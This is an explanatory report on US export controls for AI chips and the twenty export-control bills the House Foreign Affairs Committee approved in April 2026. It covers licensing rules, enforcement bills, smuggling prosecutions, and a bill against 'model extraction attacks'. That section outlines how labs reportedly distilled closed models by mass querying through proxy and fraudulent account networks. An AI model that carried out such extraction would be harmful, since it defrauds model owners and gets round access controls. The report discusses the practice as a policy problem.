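# The 2026 House bills on AI chip export controls: what they require and whether they would work

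## How do US controls on AI chips work, and how can Congress change them?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These export controls are legal limits on sending a product or technology abroad, which the government usually enforces by requiring the seller to get a licence first. The executive branch has written nearly all of the chip controls, but in 2026 members of Congress tried to write more of them into law. After approving two chip bills earlier in the year, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 22 more measures on 22 April, 20 of them on export controls and aimed mainly at China. The bills would change a system that Congress set up in 2018 and that the Commerce Department runs.

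### AI chips, and why buyers want thousands of them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Mathematically, a large AI model is a long list of numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data. Running the finished model means multiplying by those numbers again for every answer.

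Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the present dispute, performs about a thousand trillion operations a second at a precision common in training, and a well-run data centre might get 40% of that in practice. A short-lived US rule of January 2025 controlled the export of certain models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). At the 40% rate, one H200 would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations, and 30,000 of them would need about three months.

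Answering one query with a model takes far less computation than training it, but a popular service answers millions of people, and the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory. Companies therefore order chips in bulk. US licenses allow each approved Chinese buyer up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

### The statute, the agency and the licence

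The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has given much of its power over exports to the President. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the modern form of this arrangement to 1940. The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike its predecessors, it has no expiry date. The previous act lapsed for the last time in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force for the next 17 years by declaring a national emergency.

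In ECRA's statement of policy, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress told the President to restrict exports of goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm US security, but only after considering the cost to the American economy. Congress also warned that controls generally work less well when the United States applies them alone, to goods widely available elsewhere, and that warning bears on several of the 2026 bills.

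The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls day to day. It writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and keeps the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology by type and technical performance. To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter looks up the item on the list and then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The regulations cover both a laptop for a school in France and a rack of AI chips for a laboratory in Beijing, but only the chips need a licence.

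If the exporter needs a licence, BIS considers the application with other departments, including Defense, State and Energy. Congress asked them to generally decide within 30 days, in the licensing part of the U.S. Code. It also banned any fee in connection with a licence application, which became important in 2026.

BIS announces how it will judge each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows a reason to approve. Some lawyers say this amounts to a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), although BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve individual cases. Under case-by-case review, there is no presumption against the applicant.

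The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign companies and bodies, instead of restricting particular products. BIS lists those it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a special licence to supply them. The most prominent is the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. A listing does not always cut off supply, because BIS can still grant licences. Between November 2020 and April 2021, it reportedly approved more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and to SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker. Companies can also avoid the restrictions by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers.

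### How US law reaches goods made abroad

The H200 is an American design, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A control only on goods leaving American ports would not cover most of the trade in such chips, so BIS also relies on two other rules.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item comes under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Each version of the rule also has a condition about who will receive the item or where it will go. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and has it made at a factory in Taiwan. No American company takes part in the sale and nothing crosses a US border. But the factory needs a US licence to ship the chip because it uses machines built on American technology, the chip is powerful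 enough to be controlled, and the factory knows the chip is going to China.

BIS tried this approach on Huawei in 2020, extending US controls to any company that used American technology or equipment to make Huawei's chips. In October 2022, it applied the approach to advanced chips for China in general. The weakness is that the controls depend on what the chipmaker knows. Huawei later got its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC by placing orders through other design firms.

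Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item comes under US law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets that share at 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. Only parts that would themselves need a licence for that destination count. If a German company sells China a $1 million instrument containing $200,000 of such parts, the share is 20% and this rule does not cover the sale. With $300,000 of such parts, it would. For some advanced chipmaking machines bound for China, BIS has removed the allowance, so one controlled American chip inside the machine is enough, though BIS exempts exports from certain allied countries.

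US jurisdiction also continues after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a foreign reseller remains liable under US law. Nvidia or a server builder is liable for what a reseller does only if it knew of the plan, though it may not ignore warning signs. Following a chip through several foreign owners takes staff and cooperation abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS has the means, even if Congress grants the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027.

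### The controls from 2022 to early 2026

Until 2022, BIS mostly targeted individual Chinese companies. It then began controlling whole classes of chips, and Nvidia repeatedly designed new chips that stayed under the limits.

- October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips going to China and for the equipment to make them. The rule caught Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchange data with neighbouring chips more slowly.
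- October 2023: BIS changed its measure of performance so that the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Nvidia then announced the H20, a cut-down H100.
- December 2024: BIS added the fast memory that AI chips depend on and more chipmaking tools, and put 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.
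- Spring and summer 2025: BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, then approved sales in August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to China if the government received 25%.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

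The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is roughly trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. The H200 is below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, while the B200, a Blackwell chip, is above both, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

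The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to US customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must enter the country before going to China to qualify. The government can then collect its 25% as an import tariff.

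Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change in a BIS press release, saying that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". For some months there were hardly any sales, and in July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, was holding up imports, as it can even when the US has licensed a sale. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November it said that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while some 600,000 H200s reportedly sat in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

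### How a bill becomes law

When a House member introduces a bill, the House refers it to the committee in charge of the subject, which for export controls is Foreign Affairs. Committees never take up most bills. If the chair does take one up, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on it. The chair often opens the markup by offering a substitute, an amendment that replaces the bill's whole text and has usually been negotiated in private.

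The committee's January 2026 markup of the AI Overwatch Act, a response to the H200 decision, followed this pattern. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that members adopted the chair's substitute without objection, rejected a Democratic amendment along party lines, and approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting "present". In congressional terms, they "ordered it reported", meaning they sent it to the full House.

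The full House does not have to act on the bill. The majority's leaders control the schedule, and Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* identified Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who had taken no position, as key to whether the bill would get a vote. A wide margin in committee does not guarantee a floor vote when the White House objects, and David Sacks, the President's adviser on AI, had publicly opposed the bill.

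A bill that passes the House goes to the Senate, where the Banking Committee handles export controls. The Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate and vote on a bill. Both chambers must pass the same text before the President can sign it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires.

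Sponsors can avoid much of this by attaching a bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so an attached bill does not have to be scheduled separately. A president can block it only by vetoing the whole NDAA. ECRA became law this way, as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

The drawback is that a small group of negotiators settles the final text and can remove provisions. During the talks on the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, a provision requiring chip companies to serve American buyers before foreign ones had supporters in both parties. Nvidia opposed it, and it was left out of the final text. A year later, the final text of the next defence bill, published on 8 December 2026, included three of the House bills.

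### Why it matters where a control is written

BIS can issue or withdraw a regulation quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments. The H200 rule, which relaxed controls, took effect on the day it was published. Ten months later BIS tightened controls on other transactions. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, and for shipments of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Congress voted on neither change. If Congress had written the earlier H200 policy into a statute, the administration would have needed a new act, or a waiver that Congress had provided for, to relax it.

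Supporters of legislation worry that the President could trade away controls he can lift without Congress. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirements for American chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for US companies. The Congressional Research Service lists putting the post-2022 rules into statute as one way to resist pressure from China and industry to weaken them. A 2024 House Foreign Affairs Committee report had already called on Congress to "solidify" what successive administrations had done.

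An argument against writing the thresholds into statute is that chips change quickly. Nvidia had its H800 ready within months of the October 2022 rule, and BIS closed the gap a year after that rule. If the thresholds had been fixed in a statute, BIS would have had to wait for Congress to change them. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, made this objection at the January markup: "Congress is not a good regulator." The objection is reasonable for technical limits, but weaker against a bill that decides a policy question, such as whether China may buy a given generation of chips at all, and leaves the measurements to BIS.

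Congress took a middle course in April 2024, when it wrote its own foreign direct product rule for Iran. It passed the rule, called the No Technology for Terror Act, as one division of a much larger law. The Commerce Secretary can waive the requirements in the national interest but has to explain the waiver to four congressional committees, and the provision expires after seven years.

A determined administration may find a way around even an explicit statutory ban. ECRA forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration answered these prohibitions by calling its 25% charge on the H200 an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether that complies with either prohibition, and uncertain who would have legal standing to challenge it. The chip companies that pay the tariff have little reason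 to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse them the licences.

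## What did the committee approve on 22 April 2026?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all 22 measures it considered on 22 April 2026, ten of them with no votes against. The closest vote was 25 to 19, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Two of the measures do not concern export controls. One calls for a State Department report on threats to Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and the other gives the US ambassador for cyberspace extra duties before certain international conferences. Counts of 20 bills exclude these two.

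The committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March, not on 22 April as is commonly believed. On the eve of the April markup, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls on China, noted that the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act had both passed the committee "earlier this year". The mistake is easy to make because on 22 April members approved the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has a similar name and the same target. That bill would pay people to report smuggling, whereas the Chip Security Act is about checking where exported chips are.

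Most of the 20 bills would change how BIS finds and punishes violations and handles licences, and few would affect what China may buy. The main exception is the MATCH Act, which would push allied countries to stop selling China certain chipmaking machines.

| Bill | Sponsor | Purpose | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8202 | Mackenzie (R) | Allow ten years to bring an export control case | 44–0 |
| H.R. 5853, ECRA Penalty Increase Act | Self (R) | Raise the maximum civil fines | 44–0 |
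| H.R. 6322, Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Kean (R) | Reward and protect whistleblowers | 43–1 |
| H.R. 4505, Export Controls Enforcement Act | Kamlager-Dove (D) | Station more BIS officers abroad | 41–3 |
| H.R. 7003, BIS STRENGTH Act | Shreve (R) | Let BIS hire technical experts at higher pay | 42–2 |
| H.R. 4920, BIS IT Modernization Act | Crow (D) | Replace BIS's computer systems | 39–5 |
| H.R. 8288, Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act | Amo (D) | Help companies follow the rules | 39–5 |
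| H.R. 6331, ADVERSARIES Act | Miller (R) | Study purchases by Chinese-owned companies inside the US | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8169, Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act | Wagner (R) | Set a 30-day deadline for Entity List votes | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8284, BIS License Administration Enhancement Act | McCaul (R) | Tighten the handling of licences and "is informed" letters | 43–1 |
| H.R. 8289, BIS Licensing Efficiency Act | Meeks (D) | Speed up licence decisions | 44–0 |
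| H.R. 8285, Protecting American Competition Act | Issa (R) | Add a market review to some licence applications | 44–0 |
| H.R. 7962 | McCormick (R) | Amend the review of how departments settle disputes | 44–0 |
| H.R. 8036, Interagency Coordination in Export Controls Act | Baird (R) | Let other departments propose export rules | 25–19 |
| H.R. 8170, MATCH Act | Baumgartner (R) | Restrict chipmaking equipment, with allies | 36–8 |
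| H.R. 6058, STRIDE Act | Huizenga (R) | Coordinate chip controls with allies by diplomacy | 44–0 |
| H.R. 6996, Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act | Fine (R) | Promote American AI exports | 37–7 |
| H.R. 8287 | Stanton (D) | Report on whether chip controls on China work | 43–0 |
| H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Huizenga (R) | Penalise the copying of closed AI models | 43–0 |
| H.R. 6624, Biological Intellectual Property Protection Act | Davidson (R) | Control exports of synthetic DNA and RNA sequences | 30–14 |
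| H.R. 5543 | Bell (D) | Report on threats to the Baltic states | 41–3 |
| H.R. 8320 | Johnson (D) | Add to the cyberspace ambassador's duties | 41–2 |

### Larger fines, and more time to impose them

H.R. 8202 would give the government ten years from an export violation to bring a civil or criminal case, according to FDD Action's *Support Export Control Legislation at HFAC Markup* (2026). The current limit is five years. Export cases take a long time to build because investigators have to follow goods through resellers and shell companies in several countries.

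H.R. 5853 would raise the fines that BIS can impose. The current maximum is $300,000, before adjustments for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The bill would increase these limits to $1.2 million and four times the value. The maximum civil fine for an illegal $10 million sale would double from $20 million to $40 million, and for a $100,000 sale it would quadruple from $300,000 to $1.2 million. The committee approved both H.R. 8202 and H.R. 5853 without amending them.

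A larger fine deters only people who think they might have to pay it. Suppose a smuggler keeps a fifth of the sale price as profit. A fine of twice the price would, on average, exceed that profit if the chance of paying is above 10%. For a fine of four times the price, the threshold is 5%. In theory, doubling the maximum fine therefore halves the detection rate that BIS needs. But BIS can collect only from someone whose money it can reach, and a shell company in Hong Kong may have no money to collect.

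H.R. 6322 is meant to raise the chance of detection. Its sponsor, Thomas Kean, filed it again in June as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). That version would require BIS to pay informants whose original information leads to a fine of more than $1 million between 10% and 30% of what the government collects. If the government collected the full $40 million in the example above, the reward would be $4 million to $12 million.

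The informant does not have to be American, so a warehouse worker in Malaysia could claim a reward. Informants can report anonymously through a lawyer, and BIS has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. Reports about old violations count if they arrive after the bill becomes law. Finding violations is already the job of compliance staff and internal auditors, so they generally cannot collect a reward unless they warned their company at least 120 days earlier. An employee whose company retaliates can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. That right would be less useful to the warehouse worker in Malaysia, who would have to sue in a US court.

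The case for paying informants rests partly on how the government learned that TSMC had made AI chips for Huawei. According to Lawfare, an outside research firm, TechInsights, found that one of Huawei's Ascend chips appeared to come from TSMC. TSMC then reported the violation to the US authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China. Somebody at the companies that placed the orders presumably knew much earlier. It is unclear whether a few million dollars would have persuaded that person to talk, though the sums in this trade are large enough to make the offer serious.

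### BIS's staff and budget

In 2025 BIS had 11 export control officers stationed abroad. They do end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether goods are where they should be and are being used as the licence allows. In the 2024 fiscal year they made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, or roughly 130 per officer. BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, worth more than $500 billion, or about 32 applications for every check. These figures come from the findings that Sydney Kamlager-Dove attached to H.R. 4505 when she filed it in June as a defence amendment, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

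Her bill would put at least 30 officers at US embassies and consulates for five years. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted 30. At the 2024 pace, 30 officers could make about 3,800 checks a year. That would be a large improvement, but most licensed exports would still go unchecked.

H.R. 7003 addresses a shortage of expertise in Washington by letting BIS recruit up to 25 technical specialists, such as semiconductor engineers and AI researchers, outside the normal civil service process and pay them at senior officials' rates. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, estimated that each specialist would cost about $390,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, and that the whole programme would cost $45 million through 2031 (*BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act*, 2026).

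H.R. 4920 would authorise $25 million a year from 2026 to 2029 for new computer systems, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026). FDD Action expects better data analysis to help BIS spot shell companies and suspicious trade patterns. The budget office assumed that the bill would become law in fiscal 2026, but that year ended in September, so the first of the four years has passed.

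Together, the experts and the computers would cost about $35 million a year once both programmes were running, or about 8% of the $450 million that the administration has requested for BIS in 2027. The bills only authorise this spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate appropriations law. If it did not, BIS would have to meet the new deadlines with its existing staff.

The whistleblower bill is different in this respect, and could matter more to BIS's budget than either of the others. Under Kean's June text, export control fines go into a new fund that BIS can spend without waiting for an appropriation. The fund pays informants and the programme's running costs. Once it has paid all outstanding awards, BIS can use the money for enforcement in general. After the informant's share, a single $40 million fine would leave $28 million to $36 million, about what the experts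 and computers would cost in a year. At the end of each year the fund keeps $100 million, or more if pending awards require it, and the Treasury takes the rest. Because BIS would benefit financially from large fines, Congress would have reason to watch how it chooses cases.

The few votes against the enforcement bills were mostly against those that add staff, systems or services. Five members voted against the computer systems, five against the compliance help for companies, three against the officers abroad and two against the technical experts. Nobody voted against higher fines or the ten-year limit.

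### Licences and the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments, decides which companies go on the Entity List. H.R. 8169 would make it vote within 30 days on any proposal to add, remove or change an entry, though officials could still vote no. BIS would also have to review licence applications for companies added this way under a presumption of denial. The presumption is probably the more important change, given that BIS reportedly approved exports to Huawei and SMIC despite their listings, but it would not affect companies that are already listed.

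Michael McCaul's H.R. 8284 would require BIS to put its "is informed" letters through review by other departments. BIS uses these letters to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It does not have to publish a rule first, so it can act within days, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in spring 2025. The review would give the Defense and State Departments a say in decisions that BIS can now take alone, but BIS would lose some of the speed that makes the letters useful.

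H.R. 8284 also addresses the disputed meaning of "presumption of denial". *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026) says the aim is to enforce this standard for sensitive technology. The version McCaul filed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires BIS to publish the standards and factors its officials should apply, and to show them to Congress a week before publication. Exporters, and members of Congress who suspect that BIS is approving too much, could then see what it takes to overcome the presumption. The bill also requires a review of the Foundry Due Diligence rule, a January 2025 regulation that makes chip factories look more closely at who is really ordering advanced chips.

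Other members were more worried about delay. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026) blames the Trump administration for a "historic backlog" of licence applications. H.R. 8289, introduced by Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days and report more to Congress. ECRA already calls for most decisions within 30 days, so proposing a 90-day limit amounts to admitting that BIS has fallen far behind. Meeks went further after the markup, accusing the administration of an "utter failure to properly administer export controls" in a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats.

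Darrell Issa, who introduced the 90-day bill with Meeks, also sponsors H.R. 8285, which would add a competitive market review to applications for certain technology. Every member voting supported both bills, although the first bill's aim of speed conflicts with the second's aim of more scrutiny.

Max Miller's H.R. 6331 concerns a gap in the definition of an export. An American company may need a licence to sell controlled technology to a Chinese company in Shanghai, but not to sell it to that company's subsidiary in Texas, which is legally American. FDD Action says the bill would order a study of this loophole and of the risks of connected products that foreign adversaries control. Closing the loophole would presumably take another bill or a new rule.

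### Persuading allies and selling to them

H.R. 6058, the STRIDE Act, would direct the Secretary of State to negotiate with allies so that their export controls match American ones. The talks would cover chipmaking equipment, design software, intellectual property transfers and technical assistance, and the Secretary would report to Congress every quarter. The MATCH Act has an overlapping aim, but adds a deadline and a threat to extend US jurisdiction over allied equipment makers if the deadline is missed. All 44 members who voted on the STRIDE Act supported it, while eight members opposed the MATCH Act.

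Unlike the bills that restrict exports, H.R. 6996, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, is meant to help American companies sell AI abroad, including chips, software and supporting infrastructure, to partners the government trusts. It would do this through diplomacy and groups of companies bidding together. Seven members voted against it.

Promoting exports and restricting them can be consistent. A country that builds its data centres around American chips has less reason to buy from Huawei, and more to lose if it lets controlled chips through to China. But the promotion bill also makes the enforcement bills more necessary, because every large sale abroad adds to the chips BIS has to watch, and BIS has about 11 officers overseas.

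Greg Stanton's H.R. 8287 would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how US chip controls have affected China and how well they work. Giving the job to the State Department is sensible, since BIS would otherwise be evaluating its own controls.

### H.R. 8283 and the copying of closed AI models

The committee also approved a bill on AI models themselves, its furthest step beyond chips and machines. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, so customers can send questions and receive answers but never get the models' weights, the numbers set in training. A rival can still learn a good deal by sending a model a very large number of questions, saving the answers, and training its own model to give similar ones. Researchers call this distillation. It is a standard technique that companies use legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of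 their own models.

Distillation matters to chip controls because a laboratory short of chips can save some of the work by training its model on the outputs of another developer's model, which was trained on better chips. FDD Action calls this a loophole that lets China get around the controls. The bill's term for unauthorised distillation is a "model extraction attack".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed large-scale efforts to extract capabilities from their models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the campaigns involved three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and that the operators relied heavily on proxy accounts. On 23 April, the day after the markup, the White House said in a memo that it had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", mainly by entities based in China. The public evidence still comes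 mostly from the companies that say they were copied. It also does not show how much any one Chinese laboratory depends on distillation, which Just Security acknowledges even though it argues for tough measures.

#### What would count as extraction

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as Bill Huizenga introduced it, covers the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The model must belong to a US owner. The questioning must also break a barrier in at least one of these ways:

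- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It violates terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the answers.

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the number and pattern of the questions, the capabilities they focus on, whether many accounts act together, and whether the activity fits another model's development schedule. Distillation that the model's owner permits does not count as extraction. The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", which are foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to users whom the model's owner has excluded because of their location.

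The bill applies to entities in China and Russia, and also to any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing buys access to 5,000 accounts through a reseller in another country, asks an American model millions of programming questions and trains on the replies. It fits the definition because it has evaded a geographic restriction, used misrepresented credentials and broken the terms of use. The bill also covers the reseller. A student in Canada would fit the definition too if she used her own paid account to collect a few thousand answers and trained a small model on them for a thesis, against the terms of use.

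Officials are unlikely to pursue the student, but the example supports Maldonado's (2026) criticism, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, that the bill's definition is too broad. Terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid plenty of harmless conduct, so a company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms. Maldonado supports the bill but would require both account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. This definition would still cover the Beijing laboratory but not the student.

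#### The list and the sanctions

The government would have 180 days to identify who has carried out extraction attacks and who has supplied the accounts. Thirty days later it would report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. It would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". As introduced, the bill assigned the assessment and the list to the State Department. Huizenga's June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), assigns both to Commerce and keeps the same definition of extraction.

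Officials could not publish a company's confidential information without its permission. That protects the victims, but it also lets the accuser decide how much of the evidence the accused sees. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each entry, with classified sources protected. That seems a modest request, since a company could lose customers by being named, and its competitors may be the ones who name it.

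Being on the public list would not itself cut anyone off from American goods, but the bill provides two further steps that could. It would require the End-User Review Committee to vote on whether to add certain attackers, and affiliates they own by half or more, to the Entity List. It would also let the President freeze attackers' property in the United States and prohibit dealings with it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977.

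The required Entity List vote covers only attacks that take place after the government finishes its first assessment. The assessment is due on day 180 and the vote on day 210, so if officials take all the time allowed, the vote would cover 30 days of conduct. It would exclude the campaigns that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already reported, so the bill would not force a decision on the laboratories whose conduct prompted it. Perhaps the drafters wanted to give those laboratories a chance to stop. The President could still freeze assets over the reported campaigns, and BIS could still add the laboratories to the Entity List under its existing powers.

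H.R. 8283 also does not require the President to impose sanctions. Just Security defends this choice, arguing that the threat of sanctions gives the United States more to bargain with than an automatic penalty would, but concedes that Washington has a long record of disappointing responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is consistent with low expectations. It allows for five extra staff and $35 million through 2031, and projects that the new penalties would affect "very few" additional people and entities.

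Sanctions would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to the listed laboratories. Companies that have built products on Chinese models with freely downloadable weights would face hard legal questions if the government froze the developer's assets. Sanctions may discourage the next copying campaign, but they cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, and other Chinese developers can then build on the copied capabilities without querying an American model themselves.

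### The divided votes

At present BIS drafts export rules and other departments comment on them. H.R. 8036 would let the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy submit their own rules to the Export Administration Review Board, a cabinet-level body, which would vote within 30 days. FDD Action argues that this would allow a faster response to threats. The bill would help the Defense Department when it wants a tighter control and cannot get Commerce to write one. But BIS, which has the licensing staff, would have to enforce whatever the board adopted, including rules it had advised against. The committee approved the bill by 25 votes to 19.

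Stanton offered two amendments to his own bill on the effects of chip controls. Members adopted one by voice vote and rejected the other by 25 votes to 19, then approved the bill without opposition. The vote on the rejected amendment was the reverse of the 25–19 vote described above. Both look like party-line votes, with 25 Republicans and 19 Democrats taking part, but this is an inference because the committee's summary gives totals without names. The summary also identifies the rejected amendment only by number and doesn't explain why members voted as they did.

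If those party numbers are right, at least five Democrats must have voted for H.R. 6624, which passed by 30 to 14. It would require a licence to send synthetic DNA and RNA sequences to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Supporters want to stop those governments from acquiring American biotechnology for military or strategic ends. The rule would be harder to enforce than controls on chips, which smugglers have to get through customs. A DNA sequence is a string of letters that a researcher can email, and may email as part of ordinary scientific work. The bill's effect would depend largely on how BIS separated commercially sensitive sequences from those that laboratories share every day.

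The White House and the industry were the more important opponents. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) predicted objections from both and reported that they had already raised concerns about new limits on chipmaking tools. Those concerns are mainly about the MATCH Act. The smaller bills mostly give BIS money, people and powers, and Kessler himself had asked for one of these measures, the increase to 30 officers.

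### What has happened to the smaller bills since

The whistleblower bill has gone furthest. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced their own version, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), a year before the House markup, and the Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. The reward is again 10% to 30% of the fine collected. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as passed, says BIS "may" pay it, while Kean's June version obliges BIS to pay for fines above $1 million. The Senate's text also requires informants to swear to their information under penalty of perjury. A guaranteed reward matters to someone risking a career, so an informant in a large case would prefer Kean's version. One in a small case would prefer the Senate's, because it sets no minimum fine.

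In June the sponsors of at least four of the smaller bills tried to attach them to the defence bill. Huizenga filed the model extraction bill as an amendment, Kean the whistleblower bill, Kamlager-Dove the officers bill and McCaul the licensing reforms. Filing an amendment takes a member almost no effort, and the House Rules Committee decides which ones the House will debate.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three chip measures in the defence text published on 8 December. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another would require companies to track their chips, and the third is a softened MATCH Act. Only the MATCH Act came out of the April markup, and the article mentions none of the smaller bills.

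A bill that is not in the defence act has until 3 January 2027 to pass both chambers on its own. Most of the smaller bills are very unlikely to do so, even if the committee approved them by a wide margin. The whistleblower bill has an easier route because the House could pass the Senate's text unchanged and send it straight to the President, but Kean and his supporters would have to accept an optional reward.

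## How many restricted chips reach China, and how?

The enforcement bills are based on the assumption that smugglers are getting large numbers of restricted AI chips into China. The most detailed public evidence for this comes from American criminal cases. Defendants in two of them have pleaded guilty, but prosecutors still have to prove their accusations in the rest.

The cases have already influenced Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the effort new urgency.

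| Case | What prosecutors say happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Megaspeed, New York | A front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Hao Global, Texas | A businessman exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | Guilty pleas from the owner and his company, charges against two other men |
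| Thai orders, Georgia | Three men tried twice to buy servers for China and failed | Charges |
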